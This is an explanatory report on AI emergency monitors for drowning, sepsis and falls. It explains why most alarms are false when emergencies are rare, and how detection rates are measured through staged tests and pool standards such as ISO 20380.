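# AI monitors for rare emergencies: setting alarm thresholds and sharing responsibility

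## What an emergency monitor does and how it can fail

An emergency monitor is an automated system that watches continuously for a dangerous event and alerts a person when it detects signs that one is happening or about to happen. A smoke alarm is the simplest kind. Newer monitors combine cameras, hospital records or motion sensors with software trained on past examples to detect events that simple rules don't capture well, such as a swimmer lying still on a pool floor, a patient developing sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection), or an older person who has fallen at home. These monitors are already in ordinary use. More than 250 centres in the United Kingdom have some form of pool safety technology, according to RLSS UK's *Industry leaders launch new guidance on swimming pool supervision technology* (2025).

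A monitor cannot rescue anyone by itself. ISO (2026), the international standards body, states in a draft standard for pool monitors that such systems "do not save people", because a rescue needs a human being. That person, the responder, may be a lifeguard, nurse, carer or emergency call handler. The operator is the organisation that runs the monitor, and the maker is the company that designs and supplies it.

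### What sets these emergencies apart

The emergencies these monitors watch for are rare. About 4,000 to 5,000 Americans drown each year, according to PBS News' *A child can drown in seconds* (2026), and most of them are adults in lakes, ponds or the sea. Even if all the others drowned in swimming pools, a given pool could easily go for years without a death. Sepsis is far more common, but a hospital monitor repeatedly recalculates every patient's score, and nearly all of those calculations are for patients who are not about to develop it.

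The time to act is also short. *The experience of drowning* (Tipton and Montgomery, 2021) gives rough figures. A person who can no longer swim struggles at the surface for perhaps 20 to 60 seconds, and seldom for much more than 90. Film of real drownings shows no waving or calling in that time. The body is upright, the arms move just under the water and the mouth repeatedly dips below the surface. Once under, a person stays conscious for about 75 seconds on average. That figure comes from volunteers practising helicopter escapes in cold water, so it is only a loose guide to a heated pool.

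Drowning causes death or brain damage within minutes. In one study that Tipton and Montgomery cite, 88% of the people who recovered well had been under water for less than six minutes. This does not mean that someone found at five minutes will probably recover, because the figure covers only people who did well. According to the review *Epidemiology, clinical aspects, and management of pediatric drowning*, submersion for more than ten minutes is associated with bad outcomes, and submersion for more than 25 minutes is always fatal. In *Good outcome after drowning with prolonged resuscitation*, a German report on 40 children, the median time under water was 3 minutes for survivors and 10 for those who died, though only three died.

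Clinicians have hours to respond to sepsis. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction models are usually designed to warn 4 to 24 hours ahead. That window is a design target, not a measurement of how long treatment can safely wait, and the hospital death rate climbs sharply once sepsis turns into septic shock.

How quickly someone needs help after a fall depends on the injury. Someone bleeding inside the skull may have very little time, while someone with a broken hip may survive a night on the floor but be harmed by the wait. Doctors often call it a "long lie" when a person has been on the floor for more than about an hour, but that threshold is a convention, and a shorter wait isn't necessarily safe. Apple says its smartwatch's fall detection starts to summon help much sooner, once the wearer has been immobile for about a minute.

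In all these settings the harm is often irreversible, and the person in danger often cannot call for help. A drowning or unconscious person cannot shout. A patient with early sepsis may not know they are seriously ill, because the symptoms are often atypical, especially in old people and those with weak immune systems. Other people may not notice either. *An 18-year, single centre, retrospective study of long-term neurological outcomes* covers 99 children whose hearts had stopped after submersion, and someone witnessed the event in only eight cases. Lifeguards can also miss an emergency. In 2016 Anthony Cleon Grant had a cardiac arrest while swimming in a London leisure centre pool that had no monitor, and he lay on the bottom for more than five minutes before anyone alerted the lifeguard (Aquatics International, *Victim's Family Allows Lifesavers to Review Drowning Footage*).

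### From sensor to rescue

A rescue depends on six steps in sequence. A sensor picks up some trace of the event, software turns the trace into a score, the score rises above the threshold set for an alarm, the monitor sends the alarm, a responder receives it, and someone carries out the rescue.

When a swimmer's heart stops in the deep end, cameras under or above the water film the body sinking. Software that has learned what ordinary pool users look like scores the body higher the longer it stays still, and when the score passes a threshold, an alarm shows the lifeguard where to look. ukactive's *Guidance for Automated Monitoring and Detection systems* (2025), written for UK pool operators, describes this arrangement and says lifeguards should be able to reach any part of their zone within 20 seconds. Slides in APSE's *Technology in Swimming Pools* (2025) show that some systems send the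 alarm to a smartwatch, which vibrates, sounds, and displays the location and the time since the incident began. The lifeguard brings the swimmer up and starts resuscitation. Athletic Business' *In Too Deep?* describes a similar rescue in Germany, where a 77-year-old man had a heart attack during his regular swim and sank. The alarm sounded ten seconds into the incident, and a lifeguard pulled him out at once.

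On a hospital ward, a nurse does part of the sensor's job by measuring heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and temperature. These measurements go into the electronic record along with blood results from the laboratory. A model uses the record to compute the patient's risk of sepsis, say 12%. If the hospital has set its threshold at 10%, an alarm (hospital papers usually call it an "alert") appears on a clinician's screen. The clinician examines the patient and, if sepsis still seems likely, starts antibiotics and treatment to support the circulation.

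An older man trips in his kitchen. His watch detects a hard fall and then no movement. After about a minute, it taps his wrist, sounds an alarm and tries to call the emergency services. It can also message contacts he has chosen. A call handler answers, and an ambulance crew has to find the address and get through the door.

Any one of these links can break while the other five work, and the victim can die of it.

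A monitor can miss an emergency because its sensor gets no usable data. ukactive's list of hazards for pool cameras includes blind spots, glare, cloudy water and swimmers who block the lens. According to a question in France's Assemblée nationale, systems such as Poséidon, a camera-based pool monitor, detect nothing in water less than 60 cm deep, where small children play. (Lifeguards have blind spots too. A New Zealand coroner described how a bulkhead had obscured a lifeguard's view of a child who drowned (RNZ, 2025).) On a hospital ward, a blood pressure reading cannot raise a patient's warning score if nobody takes it. At home, a watch cannot monitor its owner while it is on its charger.

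A monitor can produce a poor score even when its data is good. Mou and colleagues point out that patients with weakened immune systems may show only small changes in vital signs and blood markers, so a model can underestimate their risk. Apple acknowledges that its watch cannot detect all falls. A slow slide off a chair, for instance, may not register as a hard fall.

A monitor can also miss an emergency because the score, though reasonable, falls just below the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a patient scored at 9% triggers no alarm. That patient could then die of sepsis even though the monitor worked exactly as someone had set it. For pool cameras, the threshold is partly a length of time, called the "set off time", which is specific to each pool (ukactive, 2021).

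Once a monitor detects an emergency, its alarm still has to reach someone who can help. The Dutch start-up Ocuma, which the pool operator Sportfondsen helped to found, streams images from the pool to a cloud computer, which sends a signal back to the lifeguard's watch. This relies heavily on the network for a message that has to arrive within seconds, so ukactive wants staff trained for failures of screens, watches, wifi and servers. To call for help, Apple's watch needs a mobile or wifi connection, or a recent iPhone nearby that can reach a satellite. It makes no automatic call if the wearer has turned off wrist detection, and for adults under 55 round-the-clock fall detection stays off until they turn it on. These failures are easy to overlook because a broken monitor is silent, just as a working one is when there is no emergency. ISO's draft therefore requires a system to notify its users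 when it is not functioning.

An alarm helps only if someone is free to act on it. The lifeguard may be busy with another swimmer, the nurse with another patient, and every ambulance may be out. Even a prompt responder can fail at the rescue. Drowning stops the heart by starving the body of oxygen, so the American Heart Association (2024) recommends rescue breaths along with chest compressions, and tells rescuers not to delay either while they fetch a defibrillator. In the study of 99 children, bystanders had given basic life support to 87% of those with a favourable outcome and 64% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as time under water, so basic life support may not account for the whole gap.

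### The four outcomes

A monitor may sound or stay silent whether or not there is an emergency. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital monitor watches 1,025 patients, 25 of whom develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm: 20 | False alarm: 100 |
| **No alarm** | Miss: 5 | Correct silence: 900 |

The detection rate is the share of real emergencies that set off an alarm, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that don't set off an alarm, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of alarms set off by real emergencies, here 20 out of 120, or about 17%.

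A nurse on the ward doesn't see the monitor's detection rate or specificity. She sees its alarms, and in the top row of the table five out of six are false, even though both figures sound respectable. The rarer the emergency, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Some real events are hard to place in the table. An alarm that comes too late to help should count as a miss, even if the log records it as a detection. The emergency itself can also be hard to define. The current criteria for sepsis depend on "suspected infection", and Mou and colleagues note that there is no objective and unified standard for it. ISO's draft counts a pool alarm as true if it matches one of several listed behaviours, such as staying submerged for 30 seconds while drifting less than four metres. An alarm for a teenager holding her breath on purpose would be true under that rule but false under the table's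 definitions, because nobody was in danger. Two makers using different definitions can therefore publish very different precision figures for similar equipment.

### How monitors differ

Some monitors detect an emergency that is under way, and others predict one. The fall-detecting watch detects, as do pool cameras built to the existing standard, ISO 20380, which calls for an alarm once a body lies motionless on the bottom. ISO's new draft moves the alarm earlier, to repeated submersion with a struggle, submersion without one, or floating face down and inactive. In its sales presentation, *AI verdrinkingspreventiesysteem*, Ocuma says its system is meant to warn before the swimmer loses consciousness, while current ones wait for more than ten seconds of stillness under water. Even that is early detection, because the swimmer is already in trouble. A sepsis model that warns half a day ahead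 is predicting. A lifeguard can look at the spot and know within seconds whether the alarm was true, but a nurse responding to a sepsis alarm may find a patient who seems well. If she treats him and sepsis never appears, nobody can say for certain whether the treatment prevented it or the alarm was false.

Monitors also differ in what happens after an alarm, and most only advise. Mou and colleagues describe sepsis models as decision-support tools that leave the decision to the clinician. Similarly, WIRH's *What is assistive lifeguard technology?* (2022), from a research hub on water incidents, explains that a pool system can pick up signs of distress, but a human has to determine whether the person is drowning. A lifeguard can review some pool alarms and cancel them. Apple's watch tries to call the emergency services itself, so it can get help for a wearer who is unconscious. But a false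 alarm can then take up a call handler's time as well as the wearer's, and Apple warns that very active people are more likely to set one off. A false advisory alarm does less harm, but an advisory alarm achieves nothing if nobody reads it.

The consequences of a missed emergency depend on who else is watching. In a pool with lifeguards, ukactive treats the monitor as support and warns lifeguards not to assume that it is doing their job. In a pool without lifeguards, the same cameras may be the only continuous watch, and the operator has to work out who will respond, what skills they need, and how the alarm will reach them. WIRH adds that commercial pools in the UK still need human supervision, either on the poolside or remote. Pools without lifeguards are nonetheless growing in number, and some have had deaths where safety measures were inadequate, according to *Non-Lifeguarded Swimming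 Pools Guidance*, issued by CIMSPA, the professional body for sport and leisure managers, with three partner organisations. Hospital wards fall in between, because nurses see every patient, but only at intervals. A human watcher may still notice an emergency that the monitor misses, but if it misses a fall by someone who lives alone, nobody may come until a relative or neighbour happens to visit.

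## Why most alarms are false when emergencies are rare

On the invented ward in the previous section, five alarms out of six were false, and real hospitals can do worse. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplied records software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and at Michigan a score of 6 or more set off an alarm.

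The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which patients developed sepsis. The model gave alarms in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so the other 6,128 stays with alarms did not involve sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alarm** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **All stays** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

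Precision was therefore 843 out of 6,971, or about 12%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said this meant evaluating eight patients for every case of sepsis found. The detection rate was 33% and the specificity 83%, as Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) also reports.

Most of the alarms were false mainly because the group without sepsis was 14 times as large as the group with it. The model gave false alarms for only 17% of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, but that made 6,128 false alarms, more than twice the number of patients who had sepsis. The model's poor detection rate, 33%, mattered less. If the model had caught all 2,552 sepsis cases and still given 6,128 false alarms, its precision would have been only 29%.

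### The same sum as a formula

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, does this calculation with proportions instead of counts:

true alarms = base rate × detection rate

false alarms = (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

At Michigan the base rate was 6.6%. True alarms were 0.066 × 0.33 = 0.022 of all stays, and false alarms were 0.934 × 0.17 = 0.159. Dividing 0.022 by the total of 0.181 again gives 12% as the share of alarms that were true.

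The rule can also be written in odds, which shows how much an alarm should raise a nurse's estimate of the risk. Before any alarm, the odds that a Michigan patient would develop sepsis were about 1 to 14. Patients with sepsis were roughly twice as likely to set off an alarm as patients without it (33% against 17%), so an alarm doubled the odds to about 1 to 7. Even after an alarm, then, a patient was still much more likely not to have sepsis than to have it.

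Most of a better monitor's alarms will also be false if the emergency is rare enough. The next table shows this for a hypothetical monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 99%, used to watch 100,000 people.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

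The number of true alarms falls tenfold from each row to the next, while the number of false alarms hardly changes, because most people in every row are not having an emergency. For half its alarms to be true in the bottom row, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.992%.

### One emergency in five years

Emergencies are rarer at pools than in hospitals. Suppose a pool opens 360 days a year and has one real submersion in five years. Its monitor detects 80% of real submersions and gives five false alarms a day, the limit in the international pool standard.

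Over those 1,800 opening days, the monitor gives 9,000 false alarms. It gives 0.8 true alarms on average, since there is one emergency and a one-in-five chance of missing it, so about one alarm in 11,000 is true. A lifeguard who worked there every day for two years would answer 3,600 false alarms and probably no true ones.

Catching more submersions would barely help, because a monitor that caught all of them would still give 9,000 false alarms for each true one. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but even a monitor that gave only one false alarm a week would give more than 300 for every true one.

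### What "99% accurate" leaves out

A maker could truthfully advertise the monitor in this pool as more than 99% accurate. Specificity depends on the number of non-emergencies, and someone has to decide what counts as one. Suppose the pool is open 12 hours a day, the camera records 25 frames a second, and each false alarm occurs in a different hour and counts as an error in only one frame.

| Unit of counting | Units in five years | Specificity |
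|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,800 | 0% |
| Hour | 21,600 | 58% |
| Minute | 1.3 million | 99.3% |
| Video frame | 1.9 billion | 99.9995% |

The lifeguard hears the same five false alarms a day in every row of the table. The base rate and the detection rate also depend on the unit. Emergencies occur on one day in 1,800, or in one hour in 21,600. If a swimmer lies on the bottom for a minute and the software flags 900 of the 1,500 frames, it has detected 60% of the frames and 100% of the emergencies.

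Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is even less informative. A monitor that never gave an alarm would be right on 1,799 of the pool's 1,800 days, or 99.94%. At Michigan, the sepsis model was right in 80% of stays, but a model that never gave an alarm would have been right in 93%.

The unit of counting also explains a much worse figure from the Michigan study. If clinicians re-evaluated a patient each time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation. For the figure of eight, each stay is counted once, and an alarm is true if sepsis follows at any later point in the stay. The figure of 109 includes repeated alarms, which are true only if sepsis follows within four hours. If a patient's score stays high for the whole day before sepsis sets in, the model produces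 96 high scores, but only the last 16 fall within four hours of the sepsis. The other 80 count as false, even though the patient did become septic.

(Healthcare Innovation also gives a figure of 15 patients per case for a single alarm per patient. That doesn't fit a precision of 12%, which implies about eight.)

A hospital deciding which patients to observe more closely can use the figure per stay. The larger figure is closer to the actual work of a nurse who has to go to the bedside at each alarm, although most hospitals would silence some of the repeats.

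### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that this threshold would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, point out that Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A committee at the hospital had chosen 6 for its own alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have reduced the share of cases the model missed, which was already two-thirds.

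The company also pointed to Prisma Health in South Carolina, where sepsis mortality had fallen. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues later published the study of that hospital as *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (2023). Among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality was 24.3% before the alarms went live and 15.9% afterwards. The researchers call their result hypothesis-generating. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot separate the effect of the alarms from the effects of other changes.

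Prisma's precision is harder to reconcile with Michigan's. It was 33.8%, almost three times as high, even though the threshold of 5 was lower than the one Epic had complained about. Sepsis was more common at Prisma, at 10.2% of stays, which accounts for part of the gap. But the detection rate was also higher, at 86% compared with Michigan's 33%, and a one-point difference in threshold seems unlikely to explain that.

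Much of the difference may come from which scores each team counted. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which show that a patient had it but are a poor guide to when it began. Singh explains in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* that the score can rise after a doctor has recognised sepsis and prescribed antibiotics. An alarm at that point is correct but comes too late to help the doctor recognise sepsis.

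Kamran and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan, with the threshold fixed at 6. When they counted every score up to discharge, the model detected 79% of sepsis cases with a precision of 16%. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, those figures fell to 38% and 8%. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the figures fell to 20% and 5%. These last figures are the relevant ones for a hospital that wants a warning, though they may slightly understate the model's value, since a doctor can order a blood culture without being sure of sepsis.

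In the 2021 study, 183 of the 843 patients with true alarms had not received antibiotics in time. Epic cited these as patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. An alarm could have mattered a great deal for them, but they accounted for one in 38 of all alarms.

Epic has a stronger case when it compares its model with the alternatives. Many hospitals had been using SIRS, a short checklist of signs such as fever and a fast pulse. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) notes that labour or pregnancy can be enough to meet the SIRS criteria. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports the company's own finding that its model gave alarms for 27% fewer patients than methods like SIRS. A hospital that went back to the checklist might have more false alarms.

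### The newer version

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on data from their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

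| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Precision per visit | Evaluations per case within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 60 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 43 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had a precision of 7% to 14% at these sites at the same detection rate. Even so, at least 74% of the new version's alarms were false at every site, counting each visit once. The detection rate of 60% leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour in hospital and had no blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model detected only about 42% of the total. Many of these excluded patients were probably septic on arrival, so no monitor on the ward could have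 warned anyone in advance.

A rarer emergency doesn't always mean a larger share of false alarms. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alarms were more often true. The formula still holds, because specificity also differed between the two sites. It can differ between age groups within one hospital system too. In the Boston area, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34. But precision was 14% in the older group and 23% in the younger one, although the younger group had only 54 cases. Specificity was 68% in the older group and 99% in the younger one, probably because older patients have many other illnesses that affect the same measurements. A hospital therefore can't reliably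 predict its own precision by combining a published specificity with its own base rate.

Tuttle and colleagues also calculated precision in two ways from the same data. Per patient, it was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. Per prediction, where an alarm counted as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, it was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. They argue that the usual per-patient method makes a model look better than it is, partly because it ignores false alarms raised too early in patients who later developed sepsis.

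Hospitals often mute repeated alarms for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alarms but leave precision low. In the Boston data, muting also made the model's ranking of patients little better than chance. Patients who later became septic had often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then suppressed the alarms that would have come at the right time.

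The definition of sepsis also affects precision. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Under the definition researchers commonly use, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis and precision was 11.4%. Under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 1.2% of visits involved sepsis and precision was 6.8%.

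AUROC, the most widely quoted measure of these models, is a poor guide to false alarms because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the same study, the model had a higher AUROC under the Medicare definition (0.94) than under the research one (0.89), even though its precision was worse under the Medicare definition.

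### Are false alarms pure waste?

In the tables, every false alarm counts as worthless, which is too harsh. Epic said in a 2021 statement that a low threshold also catches patients who are "deteriorating, but not becoming septic", and a nurse's visit to such a patient is useful. Epic did not say in the statement how many of these patients there were. If a quarter of Michigan's 6,128 false alarms had been useful in this way, about 34% of all alarms would have been worth answering instead of 12%.

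Some alarms counted as false may have been correct. Wong and colleagues could count a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alarm for a septic patient whom nobody treated would count as false. An alarm may also prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who does not have sepsis, and those orders can then help the alarm count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which suggests that this did not happen often.

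But a sepsis alarm is a poor way to find patients who are ill with something else, because it points the clinician towards antibiotics, which won't help someone with a failing heart. Epic sells a separate deterioration index for patients likely to die or need intensive care. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies in which that index had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.65 for the sepsis model. The two models predict different outcomes, and Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. Still, a hospital that values its sepsis alarms mainly for finding other kinds of deterioration should probably use a monitor designed for that.

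The case for false alarms is stronger at home and in the pool. An older woman whose watch detects a hard fall may get up unhurt and cancel the call. She didn't need an ambulance, but her doctor may want to know that she fell. In a pool, a child may drift out of her depth, struggle and reach the side just before the lifeguard arrives. If only one in a hundred of the invented pool's 9,000 false alarms were like that, there would be 90 of them in five years, or one every 20 opening days, compared with a single real submersion. These could be more useful to the pool than the one true alarm it might get. The pool will only know how many there are if its lifeguards write down what they saw each time, instead of just cancelling the alarm.

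## How to measure misses when there are few to count

Pool staff can measure a monitor's false alarm rate in a few weeks, because a lifeguard has to answer every alarm. The detection rate is much harder to measure. The hypothetical pool in the previous section had 9,000 false alarms in five years but only one real submersion, and a single submersion can only give a detection rate of 0% or 100%. At that rate, it would take 150 years to record 30 submersions.

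Because real emergencies are rare, makers and operators stage them. They sink a dummy or ask volunteers to fall onto a mattress, and count how often the alarm sounds. These tests are sensible, but a run of successes is weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of all emergencies. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious buyer wants to know how large p could be before a perfect run becomes a real surprise, and statisticians usually draw that line at a chance of 5%:

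(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. The table compares it with the exact answer.

| Trials, all successful | Miss rate could still be (3 ÷ n) | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A monitor that misses one emergency in ten would still detect all thirty emergencies in a set of thirty trials about 4% of the time, so a perfect score on thirty trials does not prove that a monitor is excellent. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a maker needs about 300 trials without a miss. If the monitor misses one emergency, the maker needs about 470 trials in total.

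The rule accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the staged emergencies resemble real ones and that each trial is independent of the others. Neither is easy to arrange. If the software tends to miss a pale body on white tiles, 300 drops of a dummy in a dark swimsuit won't reveal it. Ten volunteers who each fall 30 times provide 300 falls, but they show how only ten people move. Strictly speaking, the count should also restart whenever the maker updates the software or someone changes the threshold.

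### When nobody checks the silence

Real emergencies would be better evidence, but someone has to notice the ones the monitor missed, and usually nobody goes to look unless an alarm sounds.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors do the definitive test only on patients with a positive result, the measured detection rate is too high. In the extreme case it is 100%, because every known emergency is one that set off an alarm.

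*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example. A clinic scans 500 people for cancer and recommends a biopsy to the 100 with abnormal scans. Of these, 75 agree, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and five of them have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a detection rate of 91%.

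But 360 people with normal scans never had a biopsy. If cancer was as common among them as among the 40 who did, there were about 50 cancers in the normal group, not five. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The detection rate is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction depends heavily on a handful of people. If the scan were better and the 40 biopsies had found only one cancer, the corrected detection rate would be 87%. If that one patient had declined the biopsy, it would have been 100%. A better monitor leaves fewer misses to scale up, which makes the corrected figure less trustworthy.

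It can also be hard to justify checking people who seem well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lung, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers judged the scan results by whether a clot was found later.

Data on misses are even scarcer for pools. ukactive's *Drowning Detection Systems*, a research report on tests and surveys from 2019, found that operators had no standard way to report incidents and no agreed definition of one. It also mentions a maker's claim of 30 drownings detected and prevented. That figure counts only true alarms, and without a count of misses, the detection rate could be almost anything. If a swimmer struggles unnoticed by both camera and lifeguard and then reaches the side, probably no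 one will record the miss.

In principle, a pool could check for missed submersions by reviewing its recordings. The invented pool is open for 21,600 hours over five years, and its monitor misses an average of 0.2 submersions in that time. A reviewer would therefore have to watch an average of 108,000 hours of film to find one miss.

A hospital could do this more easily. In the 2021 Michigan study, 1,709 of the 31,484 stays without an alarm involved sepsis, so a doctor who reviewed 100 of them at random would find about five misses. Researchers usually rely on a computer search of the records. But a search like the one Wong and colleagues used finds only patients whom doctors tested and treated. If the model raises no alarm for a septic patient and the doctors also miss the sepsis, researchers count the lack of an alarm as correct. The true detection rate could therefore be lower than the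 published one by an unknown amount.

### What the pool standards require

The main staged test for pool cameras comes from ISO 20380, an international standard that covers public pools of at least 150 square metres. According to ukactive, the standard requires an alarm within 15 seconds, and the manufacturer must fix this delay so that staff cannot change it. The system must detect at least 80% of test submersions. During public opening hours, it may average no more than five false alarms a day over 30 days.

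Staff are supposed to do the full test every six months, in an empty pool. They divide the pool into a grid, pull a dummy from square to square on a rope, and time how long the alarm takes once the dummy lies still on the bottom. An alarm counts only if it comes within two seconds of the set-off time, so between 13 and 17 seconds for a set-off time of 15. To test for false alarms, a swimmer stands still for 40 seconds at each of five places in the shallow end. The system passes if it raises the alarm at no more than two of them.

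The dummy is 65 to 100 cm long, weighs 4 to 10 kg out of the water, and wears a woman's dark one-piece swimsuit. The standard specifies a dark colour to make up for the dummy's lack of contrast. That makes the test easier to repeat but also makes the dummy easier to see than many swimmers.

A system that detects fewer than 80% of submersions can still pass a single test with an 80% pass mark by chance. In ukactive's trials, a full test took an average of 48 drops per pool. A system with a true detection rate of 75% would pass a test of that length about one time in five.

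The standard's daily test may be more useful. Before opening, staff sink the dummy at one random spot and see whether the alarm sounds. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 10% after 30 tests without a miss, and about 1% after 300. These limits apply only to that dummy in an empty pool. The test also reveals a total system failure within a day.

Operators have to do these tests and keep the results, and ukactive found signs that many did not. It had planned to analyse pools' stored test results but dropped the idea because there were so few. At some of the pools it visited, staff could not remember anyone doing the full test.

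A German guideline from June 2019, DGfdB R 94.15, supplements the standard with a harder test. It calls for conditions as close as possible to normal use, with swimmers in the water, and encourages repeat tests under varying conditions. The pass mark is 90%. Five to eight people take part in the false alarm test, and a single alarm means failure. The tester can use an adult volunteer or a dummy with movable limbs, dressed to show as little contrast with the pool as possible.

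The German guideline is more lenient about timing, since it gives the software longer to detect a body among swimmers. It also asks for a "suitable" number of swimmers without setting a minimum, so one pool might do the test with three people in the water and another with thirty. Even so, a pass under the guideline is better evidence than a pass under the international standard, because the standard's test is done with no swimmers in the pool, and the software has to work when people are swimming.

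The first edition of the international standard, ISO (2017), is still in force after ISO reviewed it in 2023. ISO's newer draft, ISO 20288, is a separate standard for earlier signs of drowning, to be used with the 2017 standard or on its own. The German standards body DIN lists the ISO text as a draft dated February 2026.

The ISO draft would let a trained person act as the casualty, which should be more realistic than a dummy on a rope. The system must recognise 80% of all tests and at least 60% of those for each of three behaviours. It may give up to 15 false alarms a day in each pool basin, three times the older limit.

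The 60% mark is weak because it is based on so few tests. In a pool that the draft's grid divides into 24 squares, each behaviour is tested eight times. A system could recognise five of the eight struggling swimmers and 15 of the 16 other casualties, and pass with 83% overall. A system that recognises only half of all struggling swimmers in the long run would still get five or more out of eight about 36% of the time. A buyer should ask for the result for each behaviour and the number of tests behind it.

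### The 2019 pool tests

ukactive did its own tests in 2019 on four systems, each in a different 25-metre pool. Sport England, a public body, paid for the work. The makers knew about it and had an understanding with ukactive that it would not publish results for individual systems, so most of the figures are averages.

The researchers began with the international test, then repeated it in a shorter form with at least ten swimmers in the pool. They also designed a harder test with a small, lifelike dummy modelled on a child of about eight. It wore male swimwear, which covers less of the body, and they varied the colours of its skin and clothing.

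| Test | Drops | Within 2 seconds of set-off time | Within 15 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dummy, empty pool | 192 | 46% | 70% | 84% |
| Standard dummy, with swimmers | 96 | 36% | 41% | 82% |
| Lifelike dummy, empty pool | 192 | 48% | 69% | 85% |
| Lifelike dummy, with swimmers | 96 | 22% | 33% | 66% |

Under the standard's rule, the systems together fell well short of 80%, even in an empty pool. ukactive says this is because many alarms came too early, and an early alarm counts as a failure. This is a fair defence, since sounding an alarm after seven seconds instead of ten does not cause anyone to drown. When the researchers also accepted alarms up to five seconds early, the figure for the standard dummy rose from 46% to 73%. Timing errors may explain a little more of the shortfall, because a person with a stopwatch judged when the dummy had stopped moving.

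But the defence works only for the empty pool. With swimmers present, accepting the early alarms raised the figure for the standard dummy only from 36% to 39%. Just 41% of drops set off an alarm within 15 seconds, against 82% within 30. ukactive's summary says that systems generally detected the dummy too quickly, but they were more often too slow when swimmers were present, which is when detection matters most.

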